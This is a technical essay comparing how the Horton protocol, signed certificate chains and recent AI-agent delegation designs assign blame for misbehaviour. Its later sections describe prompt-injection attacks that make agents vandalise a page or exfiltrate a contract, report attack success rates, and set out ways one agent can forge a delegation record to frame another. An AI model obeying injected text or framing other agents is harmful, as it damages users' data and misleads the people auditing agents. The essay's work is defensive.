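To pass on both the smaller authority and the responsibility for using it, Alice needs a read-only object that belongs to Carol. If the page offers one, two lines in Alice's editor are enough:

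```
r = c.readOnly()
b.foo(r)
```

In a complete implementation, which handles returned capabilities, `r` is a proxy for an object of Carol's. Sending it to B starts an ordinary introduction, and Carol makes a stub that holds Bob's Who and leads to the read-only object. The restriction also holds after further introductions. If Bob passes `r` on to Dave, Dave's stub leads to the same read-only object, so Dave can't replace the text.

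This tension between attenuation and responsibility is an inference from how the stubs work. Miller and colleagues say that Alice can keep full responsibility when she delegates, but they don't discuss what happens when she wants to limit the access and give the responsibility away. Doing both restricts her to limits that Carol thought of in advance. Carol may well offer a read-only page, but she probably won't offer one that lets Bob correct spelling in the third paragraph until Friday. Alice can write that wrapper herself in a few minutes, if she is willing to answer for what Bob does.

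Similarly, a Sandstorm application defines its own permissions, such as reading and writing, and users choose among them when they share. Renshaw and Varda mention a music application with separate permissions for listening, controlling the audio, uploading and editing tags. Users can't add a fifth permission when they share, but the platform can apply the four existing ones to each person by name.

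Horton could partly do this if `intro` accepted a list of permitted messages. Alice would ask for a stub that lets Bob send only "getText", and Carol's code would enforce the list at LB. The published protocol has no such argument, and a list of message names still couldn't express the rule about the third paragraph.

The same problem arises if Alice wants to be able to revoke Bob's access herself. Miller, in the discussion Karp started, calls revocation "temporal attenuation", since the holder has the full authority until somebody revokes it. Alice can give Bob access through a wrapper that she can disable, but then she is responsible for his requests. If she uses an ordinary introduction instead, Bob is responsible, but only Carol can revoke his access.

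### Three kinds of misbehaviour

So far the misbehaviour has come from the caller, the party making requests. In the exchange Shapiro started, Miller listed this as one of three kinds of misbehaviour that Horton covers. The second is misbehaviour by the called party, and the third involves an introducer, who can be answerable to either side for the other's conduct. Miller added that this is "recursive through introduction chains", and that the kinds mix because an introduction is itself a call.

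Dave misbehaved as a caller, so Carol holds him responsible for the vandalism. She may also hold Bob responsible for introducing Dave, and Alice for introducing Bob. The table of stubs to close follows this chain of responsibility and adds the points where it can stop.

Now suppose that Dave is honest, but the page accepts his corrections and then silently discards them. Dave's log at P7 records Carol as the party responsible for serving the request. If Dave doesn't know her, he can hold Bob responsible for recommending a bad page, and Bob can hold Alice responsible for recommending it to him.

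The logs are much less help in this direction. Carol makes every stub, so she has the chain of callers in one place. Dave's log shows in entry 6 that the page came from Bob, but not how Bob got it. Only Bob's entry 3 leads to Alice, and Dave has to rely on Bob to disclose it. With ten people between Alice and Dave, Carol could still trace an abusive edit from her own log alone, but Dave would need all ten to cooperate to trace a bad page back to Alice. The published papers don't mention this difference, which follows from who receives each request for an introduction.

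Even so, Carol may have to rely on the others to do something about Dave, because she has his Who but may not know who he is or how to reach him. Bucci and colleagues expect this in long chains, where the system that keeps the log may be unable to identify someone whom the person who delegated does know. They describe blame as passing along the chain one link at a time, so nobody needs an identity that everyone recognises. Carol would complain to Alice, whom she knows, and tell her that the trouble came through Bob. Alice would take it up with Bob, and Bob with Dave. Carol can close S7 at once, without waiting for the complaint to reach Dave.

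Either party to an introduction can also misbehave. If Bob keeps introducing vandals, he misbehaves as a caller of S3, even if he never edits the page. Carol can take away his right to introduce people but let him keep proofreading. If Carol answers his request with a stub for the wrong page, she misbehaves as the called party. Dave will probably complain to Bob, because Bob sent him the page.

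## The same delegation made with signed certificates

Karp and Miller, two of Horton's authors, disagree about whether Horton is the most direct way to assign responsibility. In the exchange that Shapiro started in September 2025, Karp said that Horton was meant for systems whose capabilities are object references, and that assigning responsibility is "more direct" when the capabilities are certificates. Miller replied that Horton works on top of any object-capability system, including one built from certificates. He thought that going beneath the object-capability level to use other information in the certificates would probably break Horton's logic, and he asked Karp for an example with a different outcome "that is not clearly worse".

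A certificate capability is a signed statement that grants a permission to the holder of a key. The holder keeps the private half of the key secret and signs requests with it, and anyone with the public half can check the signatures. The holder can also sign further certificates that pass the permission on.

### Karp's scheme

Karp answered with a design. In his version Alice owns the resource. Here Carol owns the wiki page, as before, which makes the chain one link longer but doesn't change the steps. By the time Dave has access, there are four certificates:

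```
root:   key kC   name "me"            signed with kC
cert1:  key kA   name "Alice"         signed with kC   proof: root
cert2:  key kB   name "proofreader"   signed with kA   proof: cert1
cert3:  key kD   name "spelling"      signed with kB   proof: cert2
```

Each certificate also lists what its holder may do, in this case read the page and replace its text. The delegator chooses the name, which only the delegator needs to understand. The key is new for each certificate. Bob, for instance, creates kB, keeps the private half and gives Alice the public half to put in cert2. He remembers kB as the key for the access he got from Alice.

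To replace the text, Dave signs a request with kD and attaches the chain. A verifier that Carol controls checks that the holder of kD signed the request, that the holder of kB signed cert3, and so on back to Carol's key. It also checks that nobody passed on more authority than they had.

If Dave's new text is abuse, Carol looks at the certificate she issued, finds her name for Alice and complains to Alice. Alice recognises "proofreader" as Bob and complains to him, and Bob does the same with Dave. If the page silently discards Dave's corrections, the complaint goes the other way. Dave knows to complain to Bob because he made kD for the access he got from Bob, and Bob knows to complain to Alice because he made kB for the access he got from her.

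The certificates cover requests but not answers. To be sure that the bad service came from Carol, Dave also needs something like a connection secured with her key. Under Horton, he knows from the handshake that Carol supplied the stub.

### SPKI and Petmail

Karp pointed out that he had not invented certificate capabilities and referred to SPKI, a design from the 1990s. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999), also known as RFC 2693, explains the reasoning behind it. An SPKI certificate connects a permission directly to a key, with no name in between. Anyone who needs a name "for logging purposes or even for punishment after wrong-doing" looks up the key's owner separately. A mistake in that lookup may mislead an investigator, but it doesn't give an attacker access.

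SPKI took its approach to names from SDSI, a design by Ron Rivest and Butler Lampson. Like petnames, SDSI names are local and need to be unique only for the person who assigns them. Karp's names for delegates follow the same idea.

Ellison and colleagues illustrate delegation with a firewall in front of a US Defense Department network. If the firewall used an ACL, it would need a huge list of people, and more lists of who could change the first one. With certificates, it stores a single entry, which lets the Secretary of Defense's key delegate all access. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to delegate it. The firewall needs no mass storage and could fit in one hand. Under Horton, the firewall would have to make a stub for every person in the chain and be reachable each time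 it made one.

The Horton paper's other example of this approach is Petmail, a 2004 system by Brian Warner. Warner calls it a spam-resistant mail system in *Petmail*, his description of a later program with the same name. Miller and colleagues credit both SPKI and Petmail with showing that Alice can give Bob access to C without Carol taking part.

### What Carol learns, and when

Alice can therefore sign cert2 offline, as long as Bob has already given her a public key. But Carol can't refuse the introduction or ask for a reason. If Bob never uses his certificate or passes it on, she doesn't find out that he had it. After an incident, Carol can use her Horton log to identify everyone she made a stub for, whereas from the certificates she has received she can identify only the people who made requests and those above them in the chain.

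Dave, however, learns more than he would under Horton, because he has to hold the whole chain to present it. Bucci and colleagues list this as an advantage, since each delegator, rather than a central token issuer, decides what information to attach. But if Alice had named Bob "cheap proofreader, check his work", Bob, Dave and Carol could all read it. She could be more discreet by using an opaque number that she can look up.

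The chain also helps Dave trace a bad page. He no longer depends on the people between him and Alice to disclose the links, and he can prove that his access goes back to Carol's key. He still needs help to find out who holds the keys in between.

Carol has a similar difficulty if Dave gets the page from Alice as well as from Bob. Under Karp's scheme, he has two unrelated keys and probably two different names, so Carol can't tell that the requests come from one person. Under Horton, both of his stubs store the same Who, which makes it easier for Carol to block him, and also to build up a file on him.

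### Whether Alice can keep the blame

In Karp's scheme, Carol complains to Alice about anything that anyone further down the chain does. Horton works the same way when Bob might be Alice's invention, but it lets Carol move the responsibility to Bob once she knows he is independent. With a key made for a single certificate, she would first need evidence that the key is Bob's, which she could get by asking him to sign a message with it.

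If Alice wants to keep Bob out of the record altogether, she can sign his requests herself or lend him the private half of kA. Bucci and colleagues call lending the key impersonation. It does less harm than handing over a Be object, because kA belongs to one certificate, but it lets Bob delegate the page to others in Alice's name.

Alice has a better option, since Ellison and colleagues allow a delegator to create another key pair and delegate to it. She could name the new key "me, for the proofreader" and lend it to Bob. His requests would then go straight to Carol under a chain that contains only Alice's keys, and Alice could revoke his access without losing her own. The nearest equivalent in Horton is the relay in which Carol makes a second stub in Alice's name, but only Carol can shut it off.

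The SPKI group knew that people could lend keys, so some members opposed any restriction on delegation, much as Karp later did. The group still included a yes-or-no field for permission to delegate. It assumed that users would value their private keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying.

### The cost of checking a chain

Certificates add extra work when somebody uses access, rather than when somebody shares it as in Horton. Assuming the verifier already trusts Carol's key, each of Dave's requests takes four signature checks, one for the request and one for each of the three delegations. A chain of n delegations takes n + 1 checks. Bucci and colleagues note that signing takes a lot of computation and that verifying a long chain takes more. They suggest keyed hashes, which work in much the same way but need less computation.

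SPKI offers a way to shorten the chain. It treats a certificate as five items: the issuer I, the subject S who receives the permission, a yes-or-no value D for whether S may delegate, the authorization A and the validity dates V. Two adjoining certificates reduce to one:

```
(I1, S1, D1, A1, V1) + (I2, S2, D2, A2, V2)
    ->  (I1, S2, D2, A1 ∩ A2, V1 ∩ V2)

if S1 = I2, D1 is true, and both intersections succeed
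```

Suppose Carol lets Alice read and replace the text until June, and Alice lets Bob read it until August. These two grants reduce to Carol letting Bob read it until June. Carol's verifier can reduce Dave's whole chain in this way and sign the result as a new certificate, so his later requests need only two checks.

But the result omits the person in the middle, who is both S1 and I2. The short certificate is enough to decide whether Dave may read the page, but it doesn't show that his access came through Alice and Bob. If Carol wants to know whom to complain to, she has to save a copy of the original chain before replacing it.

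### What a leaked credential allows

Anyone who finds a copy of cert3 can read the names and permissions in it but can't use it to edit the page. Karp explained on a W3C mailing list that using a certificate as a capability requires proving knowledge of the matching private key. He told Miller that exposing a certificate therefore carries little risk. A bearer token lacks this protection because it works for whoever presents it.

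A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can edit the page and nothing in the chain shows that someone other than Dave signed. If Dave made the key for one certificate alone, the thief can use only that certificate's permissions, but if he uses the same key everywhere, the thief can use all his permissions. Horton's stubs resemble bearer tokens here. A memory-safe language prevents anyone from guessing or copying a reference to S7, but if Dave's code gives the reference away, whoever receives it can act in Dave's name.

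### A request attached to the wrong permission

Sending a request through an object reference also shows permission to make it, but certificates put the request and the permission in separate documents that must be linked. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a deployed certificate capability system that signed the two separately. An adversary exploited this by attaching a different request to a valid set of permissions. The repaired system used one signature to cover the request and the permissions.

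The flaw affects blame as well as access. Suppose Dave sends the request "delete all text" with his permission for the practice page, and the request doesn't name the page. Someone who can intercept his messages might attach the request to his permission for the front page. Carol would then have two genuine signatures that seem to show Dave deleted the text on the front page, which would be more convincing than an ordinary log entry.

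According to Bucci, two current certificate formats avoid the problem. UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) and ZCAP (Authorization Capabilities) both sign the request and the delegation together, with the private key that matches the public key in the delegation.

### How UCAN and ZCAP name the parties

The UCAN delegation specification, a release candidate for version 1.0, has three required fields for parties. They are `iss` for the issuer, `aud` for the recipient and `sub` for the subject, normally the party that started the chain. Each contains a decentralised identifier, or DID, a text string that can encode a public key. Bob's and Dave's certificates would look like this:

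```
cert2:  iss = Alice   aud = Bob    sub = Carol
cert3:  iss = Bob     aud = Dave   sub = Carol
```

The recipient of one certificate must match the issuer of the next. The format has no required field for a name that means something only to the delegator, but Alice could put one in the optional `meta` field, which her signature also covers. Bob could use a new DID for each delegation, so Karp's scheme would fit within UCAN. If he keeps one DID for years, Carol can recognise him in different chains, as she can with a Who.

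UCAN also lets one identity span several devices. Alice's main DID can pass everything it receives, now or later, to her phone, tablet and laptop. In the specification's example, an email server grants permission to Alice's main DID, and her tablet uses it by presenting both delegations. Alice can be held responsible for the message, and the server can still identify which device sent it. Devices that share one Be object can't be told apart this way.

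ZCAP also identifies the recipient by key. In an early draft, each grant named one of the recipient's keys and pointed to the grant above it in the chain, and the delegator signed it. Karp (2026) explained in *Certificate capabilities* that a ZCAP request includes the authorising certificate, while a UCAN request can point to it.

Other systems let a request identify the resource by a string, such as a web address, and use the certificate only as evidence of permission. Karp (2026), in *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities*, found a case where this fails. One person gives Bob permission to query a resource, and another gives him permission to update it. Bob wants to pass the first permission to a service as one argument and the second as another, but both arguments are the same string, so he can't show which permission he means by each. The same ambiguity could affect responsibility.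 If Dave has access to the page through both Alice and Bob, a request containing only the page's address doesn't show which of them should be held responsible for it. Under Horton, Dave has to send the request through one stub or the other.

### Non-repudiation and audit

Karp told Miller that one difference between the two schemes was auditability, because certificates contain the information about misbehaving callers and misbehaving services. Miller asked whether he meant non-repudiation. Karp thought the two were different. Non-repudiation usually concerns two parties, as when Alice can prove to a judge that Bob is responsible for an action. An audit usually involves a third party that monitors many others, and it may prove nothing to a judge. To protect privacy, an audit might show that an interaction took place without showing the details.

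Suppose Carol accuses Dave of replacing the page and he denies it. Under Horton, an auditor has only Carol's log, which she could have made up. With certificates, she can produce a request signed with kD, which she couldn't have signed herself. But if Dave made kD for this one certificate, only his records and Bob's connect it to him, and Bob could have created the key himself, so the auditor has to rely on Bob's word instead of Carol's.

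A key that others already know to be Dave's would be stronger evidence of his responsibility than one of Karp's single-use keys. Ellison and colleagues want the link between key and name to be "secure enough to satisfy lawyers or private investigators", and single-use keys don't achieve that on their own. Signatures also don't show that a record is complete, since Carol could leave out requests that embarrass her.

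Miller considered non-repudiation separate from Horton, which has it only if the underlying capability system does. The 2007 paper had treated the lack of non-repudiation as a goal. In Miller's view, auditing under Horton works only if the auditor believes each party's own records. That condition may be easy to meet in a routine review inside one company, where nobody disputes the logs.

### Are the two schemes equivalent?

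Miller called Karp's scheme "certainly close to the Horton logic, if not identical", but said he had no time to look for differences. He later asked whether the scheme was security-equivalent to Horton running on certificates that support non-repudiation. He saw no immediate reason why it wouldn't be, and Karp said equivalence wouldn't surprise him. Neither offered a proof, and Karp never gave the example Miller had asked for.

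The published designs suggest some examples, one of which is Bob's power over Dave. Under Horton, Bob can't revoke an introduction himself and has to ask Carol. UCAN lets Bob, as an issuer in the chain, revoke a delegation further down. This outcome is different and hardly worse, though Miller could reply that it concerns revocation and not responsibility, and a new message to Carol's stubs would give Horton the same ability.

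Another example arises when Alice wants to limit Bob's access and also make him responsible for using it. Horton restricts her to limits that Carol provides, such as a read-only page. In UCAN, Alice can write conditions on the arguments of a request, and Carol's verifier has to enforce them. If Carol's page accepts a paragraph number when someone replaces text, Alice could include these lines (with the date written out in words):

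```
cmd:  "/page/replace"
pol:  [["==", ".paragraph", 3]]
exp:  Friday at midnight
```

Bob can now change only the third paragraph, only until Friday, and under his own name. Alice still can't restrict him to correcting spelling, because the conditions only compare values in the request.

Certificates can also reveal more than object references do. In *Certificate capabilities*, Karp considers a certificate that covers two unrelated files. When the holder uses it to read one file, the service learns that the holder can also read the other. Karp has recommended that holders first delegate access to just the one file to themselves, which requires an extra signature and an extra link to verify. But the new certificate depends on the old one, so a service that checks the whole chain still learns about the second file.

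A proof would have to define which of these differences count. One reasonable definition would treat the schemes as equivalent if, for every possible sequence of delegations, requests and attempts to cheat, the same requests succeeded and each honest party held the same party responsible under both schemes. The proof would have to cover invented identities, lent keys and relays. It would also have to state what each party knows, because Carol's judgment of Bob depends on whether she knows he is independent of Alice.

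One sequence is enough for a counterexample, and the attack with a counterfeit Who provides one against Horton's short published code. The attack makes Carol blame Bob for Alice's edits. Under Karp's scheme, Alice would need Bob's private key to do that. But the difference disappears once Bob's code checks that the Who is genuine, so a convincing counterexample would have to still hold after repairs of this kind.

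Sharing access while Carol is unreachable looks like the best candidate. Alice can sign a certificate without Carol, but she can't make a stub on Carol's machine. In 2007, Miller and colleagues left for future work how to do this with object-capabilities and without explicit cryptography, and nobody appears to have published a solution.

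## How delegation tokens for AI agents record responsibility

Suppose Alice asks her AI editing agent to tidy up Carol's wiki page. The editing agent passes the job to Bob's proofreading agent, which starts a subagent to check the spelling. The subagent replaces the page with abuse, perhaps because somebody hid an instruction to do so in the text it was reading, an attack known as prompt injection. In her log, Carol finds only the credential of the server that ran the subagent.

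Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *INTERSAGE* that a credential of this kind ties a key to one running instance of a program. Carol learns nothing from it about Alice, the editor or the proofreader. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who requested a task, the agent that chose an action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

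Developers can work around the problem with existing tools such as OAuth, the standard that lets one application use a person's account at another without their password. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), unmodified OAuth forces agents either to replay the user's own token or to use a fixed key with overly broad access. If the subagent replays Alice's token, Carol will blame Alice. If it uses a fixed key, she can blame whoever holds the key, which may be every agent in the company.

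Designs that try to do better keep the record of delegation in one of four places: a token that a central server issues, a chain that the delegators sign, a central table, or the system that delivers the messages.

### OAuth tokens with an actor claim

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way for a program to trade one token for another. The standard is also known as RFC 8693. An agent sends an authorization server the user's token, along with a credential of its own. The server checks both and issues a new token with two names in it: `sub` for the user and `act` for the actor, the party acting on the user's behalf. Further exchanges nest the earlier actors inside the latest one, so Carol would receive something like this:

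```
{ "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "speller",
    "act": { "sub": "proofreader",
      "act": { "sub": "editor" } } } }
```

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* for building agent delegation on OAuth because it would work with the web's existing infrastructure. Companies can already do this. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The company's sign-on server adds the agent's name during the token exchange, and each further agent adds one level of nesting, producing what the paper calls a "complete, cryptographically bound delegation trail".

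Only the server signs the token, so Carol can tell that nobody has altered it, but the agents it names haven't signed anything. According to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the OAuth mailing list in February 2026, services that follow the standard are to base access decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". Carol may therefore log the editor and the proofreader, but she shouldn't let their names decide what the subagent may do. The nesting doesn't limit anyone's access either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a chain from reducing the authority at each step.

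Several proposals try to specify what the standard leaves open. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) replaces the nested names with a list of steps, each recording a delegator, a recipient, a time and a set of permissions. The service checks that the recipient of one step is the delegator of the next and that no step adds permissions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make the various kinds of OAuth token represent actors consistently, which they currently don't.

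The most thorough proposal is *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June 2026 draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues. It gives each chain an identifier that stays the same throughout, and lets a company choose whether services see the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. In its stronger versions, every actor signs a proof of its own step.

Nobody seems to have measured how often nested actor claims lead an investigator to the right agent. The available figures are about authentication, which a service needs in order to name its callers reliably in a log, whatever kind of token it uses. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live MCP servers, of which about 41% offered tools without authentication. The cited study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw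 in every one.

### A chain that each delegator signs

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, drops the central server. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol, and its tokens grow by one block each time an agent delegates. The example would produce a token like this:

```
block 0   signed by Alice's system     read and replace text, 30 minutes
block 1   signed by the editor         to the proofreader: "correct this page"
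block 2   signed by the proofreader    to the speller: "check the spelling"
block 3   signed by the speller        "completed", cost, hash of the result
```

This is close to Karp's certificates, with two additions. Each delegator must state a purpose, though the service checks only that the text isn't empty. After finishing the work, an agent can add a completion block describing the result. Long-lived agents get their identities from a web domain. An agent that starts a short-lived subagent generates a key pair for it, and the public key is the subagent's identity.

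Prakash ran six attacks 100 times each against AIP, against an ordinary signed token and against a system with no signatures. The attacks included using a tool outside the grant, delegating too many times, altering the token and leaving the purpose blank. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. The ordinary token stopped four of the six attacks, and the unsigned system stopped none.

These results show that the checks work as intended, but not much more. An ordinary token has no field for a purpose or a maximum number of delegations, so it was bound to miss the two attacks that AIP alone caught. The checks are also deterministic, so 100 repetitions of an attack add little to the first. None of the six attacks involved an agent trying to shift blame.

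The speed measurements are more informative. Checking a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond, and each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and verifying the tokens took 2.4 milliseconds out of an average of 2.7 seconds. The model accounted for nearly all the rest. These tests ran on one machine and so leave out network delays, but signing a chain clearly takes little time compared with running an agent.

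### Signed delegation under one policy engine

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines signed delegation with central control. Before calling a tool, an agent states its purpose, and a policy engine decides whether to allow the call. The engine also checks where sensitive values came from. For example, it refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, and not in the user's request. If the engine allows the call, it issues a short-lived token for that agent, action and session. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token and checks that it names the agent presenting it.

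An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session by signing a further grant. The new token covers the same action and resource, and its budget and lifetime can't exceed the original's. One shared log records all decisions and delegations, and every token the engine issues contains a reference to the log entry for the decision behind it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran two standard collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054:

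| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

When there was no attack, the agents' task completion rate was 2 to 7.2 percentage points lower with AGENTCAP than without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Even so, the reductions in successful attacks are large, and they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

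The evidence on delegation is much more limited. AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Horton was designed for delegation between agents and servers with separate administrators, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave to future work.

### A central table of grants

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole chain of delegation in one table. Each entry records who holds a capability, what it permits, which capability it came from and whether anyone has revoked it. The permissions cover a purpose, kinds of data, operations and destinations. A monitor outside the model checks every proposed action against the table and logs its decision.

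In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent passes the formatting to a worker. A clause in the contract tells the reader to send the contract's contents to an outside web address. If the worker tries to do so, the monitor blocks the transfer, because the worker's entry allows it to send data only to the user. Revoking an entry also revokes everything derived from it. In Horton, Carol would have to add a table of stubs to get the same effect.

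Tran-Truong and colleagues first tested the monitor against 45 attacks across five office tasks, and it blocked them all. They point out that any correct implementation would do so, because every attack required something the table didn't allow. The test also showed that the models themselves offer little protection, since two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases.

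A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions the agents already had. Three of them leaked secrets despite DelegateGuard, compared with 18 without any checks. A plain list of permitted destinations also let only three through, so the table added nothing on this measure. DelegateGuard did better on cancelled tasks, blocking all five attempts by a worker to send its data after the user had cancelled, while the plain list allowed them all.

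In 90 longer runs with Qwen2.5-7B, 45 were under attack. Secrets leaked in 38 of the attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks occurred in the code-review task, where the worker had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor which ignores the content of messages can't prevent this, because if it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret. The same applies to write access to a wiki. DelegateGuard's log should help in dealing with such leaks afterwards, but the tests counted leaks and didn't examine whether the log identified the right agent.

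The results also depend on whoever fills in the first entry. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to that entry, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded.

### A kernel that names the sender

*SEND* (Goes, 2026) describes a different way to decide whose name goes into a log, though its design isn't specific to AI agents. A kernel attaches the sender's identity to every message, and both are recorded in the receiver's log. Programs can't change the recorded identity or message, and no object can read another's log.

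The kernel distinguishes persistent objects, which have an identity and a log of their own, from ephemeral code, which has neither. When an object runs ephemeral code, the code acts under that object's identity. Goes's delegation case study traces three messages to a server that reports whom it sees as the caller:

| Who starts the request | Who delivers it | Caller the server sees |
|---|---|---|
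| Object 14 | ephemeral code | 14 |
| Object 16 | different ephemeral code | 16 |
| Object 18 | persistent object 17 | 17 |

Who appears responsible therefore depends on the type of delegate. If the editor runs the spelling checker as ephemeral code, Carol sees the editor as responsible. If the spelling checker is a persistent object, she sees the spelling checker as responsible, and only the spelling checker's own log records that the editor sent it a message.

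Goes reports no measurements, so the traces and proofs are the only evidence. There are also two obstacles to using the kernel for AI agents. First, a message from one kernel to another loses its sender's identity and is marked only as coming from "outside", so two companies with separate kernels would need a further protocol. Second, programs in the kernel must always give the same output for the same input, so a language model would probably have to run outside, with an object inside the kernel to represent it. The kernel's record of that agent would then be only as reliable as the login system connecting the model to the object.

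### Five questions about responsibility

The table compares these designs with Horton. Its answers about shifting and keeping blame are mostly inferences from how the designs work, because none of the experiments tested them.

| Design | Who issues identities? | Who writes the log? | Can a delegator forge a record against the delegate? | Can a delegator keep the blame? | Is the party that serves a request accountable? |
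|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server | The server writes the chain, and each service logs the tokens it receives | Yes, with the delegate's credential | Yes, by sharing its token | Only under an optional part of a draft |
| AIP | Domain owners, or the delegator for a short-lived subagent | Each delegator signs its own block | Yes, unless the service also authenticates the caller | Yes, by sharing its token | Agents can report on their own work, but tools don't |
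| AGENTCAP | Whoever runs the system | The policy engine and related components | No, if the gateway identifies agents correctly | Yes, by making the call itself | No |
| DelegateGuard | Whoever runs the system | The monitor | No, if the monitor identifies agents correctly | Yes, by making the call itself | No |
| Send kernel | The kernel | The kernel | No | Yes, by running the delegate as ephemeral code | Only if someone replays the full record |
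| Horton | Each party | Each party, for itself | No, if every Who is genuine | Yes, by using its own stub or a forwarder | Yes, in the caller's log |

**Forging a record.** The chain-splicing write-up describes an attack on OAuth. Suppose the editor is malicious, has a token to act for Alice, and finds the proofreader's credential in a shared log. It sends both to the authorization server, which checks each separately and can't tell that they don't belong together. The server issues a valid token that names the proofreader as acting for Alice through the editor, although the proofreader took no part. If the new token works for whoever presents it, the editor can use it to vandalise the page, and Carol will record the proofreader as the one who did it.

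The standard's optional field listing who may act for a user doesn't help if the proofreader is on the list. OIDC-A's check doesn't help either, because the names in the false chain are consistent with each other. The signed steps that Prasad and colleagues propose should stop the attack, unless the editor has also stolen the proofreader's signing key.

AIP appears to have a simpler weakness. In Prakash's worked example, the service verifies the signatures on the blocks, but the requesting agent doesn't sign the request. The editor could therefore write a block delegating to the proofreader, keep the token and use it without the proofreader's credential. Carol would see a valid chain ending with the proofreader. Alice could frame Bob in the same way with an unwrapped stub.

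Carol could prevent it by authenticating the connection and checking that the caller matches the last name in the chain, or by requiring each request to be signed, as UCAN and ZCAP do. Neither method helps with a short-lived subagent, because the agent that started it generated its private key and may have kept a copy. That probably matters less, because only that agent has vouched for the subagent, so Carol has no reason to treat the two as independent.

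AGENTCAP and DelegateGuard avoid these attacks by relying on a central component that identifies which agent is making a request. This is reasonable inside one company. If Alice, Bob and Carol distrust each other, they would first have to agree on who runs that component, and its operator could write anything in the log.

A delegator can also get an agent blamed without forging anything, by giving it bad instructions. AGENTCAP, for example, punishes agents automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and a refused request reduces it by 30%. By default, an agent loses permission to write after two refusals and all its access after three. An editor that wanted to get rid of the proofreader could try to persuade it to make three forbidden requests, and the log would correctly record that the proofreader made them.

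DelegateGuard's records could help here, because they note whether a tool, shared memory or another agent influenced each proposed action. In the experiments, the researchers knew what had influenced the agent because they had planted the attack. In practice, it may be hard to tell which of the many texts a model has read caused it to act. Horton doesn't solve this either, but the proofreader's operator would at least have a log entry of the editor's request.

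Every design lets a delegator take the blame for its delegate, because an agent can always make a request on another's behalf. The designs differ in whether the delegator chooses to do so. Under the Send kernel, an agent that runs somebody else's code as ephemeral code puts all of that code's actions under its own name, just as Solitaire runs under the user's name on a desktop computer. This is convenient for a trusted helper, but a malicious one could use it to frame the delegator. Similarly, when a subagent replays Alice's OAuth token, Alice gets the blame for an agent she may not know exists.

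The other schemes mainly record who made a request, but each Horton proxy also stores the name of whoever is responsible for answering it. This is Horton's biggest difference from them, and it matters a lot for AI agents because prompt injection often arrives in the answer. If a tool returns a page with a hidden instruction and the agent obeys it, AGENTCAP lowers the agent's trust score but doesn't change the tool's reputation.

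AIP comes closer with its completion blocks, but these are optional and, by default, nobody checks them. Prakash notes that a dishonest agent can sign a false report. The blocks also cover the agent that did the work but not the tool it used. In the worked example, the search service returns results without signing anything. The draft by Prasad and colleagues lets a recipient sign that it accepted responsibility for a request, which would give the caller useful evidence. The signature wouldn't show whether the recipient did the job properly, and the draft leaves signed statements about results for later.

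In principle, someone with the full record of the Send kernel's transactions can rerun them to reconstruct everything an object returned. But that record belongs to the operator, so a caller that received a bad answer can't use it without the operator's help.

### Whether these designs draw on Horton

The papers on AIP, AGENTCAP, DelegateGuard and the Send kernel don't cite Horton, and none of the four designs uses it. Two of the papers do cite closely related work. Tran-Truong and colleagues cite *Capability Myths Demolished*, and Goes cites both that paper and Miller's 2006 dissertation. So the field having forgotten capabilities doesn't fully explain the omission.

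Wei and Xiong cite Horton in their November 2026 paper but don't use the protocol. They describe it as addressing the question "*who* authorized this?" and present their own model, AGAC, as answering that question for agents that decide for themselves what to request. Their description of Horton is slightly inaccurate, since under the protocol Alice can be responsible for something she never authorized. Wei and Xiong define what an agent may do by its effects, such as the data it discloses or the money it spends. They haven't yet measured how the model works in a deployed system.

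## An orchestrator, a subagent and an outside service under Horton

Nobody appears to have tried Horton with agents built on language models. The published versions, such as the Scala one by Terse Systems, connect ordinary program objects. In April, Dalugoda (2026), of the company Helixar, wrote about building a demonstration with live agents, but it was for HDP, a different scheme that traces an agent's actions back to a person. The example below is therefore reasoned from the Horton paper and its code and has not been tested by experiment.

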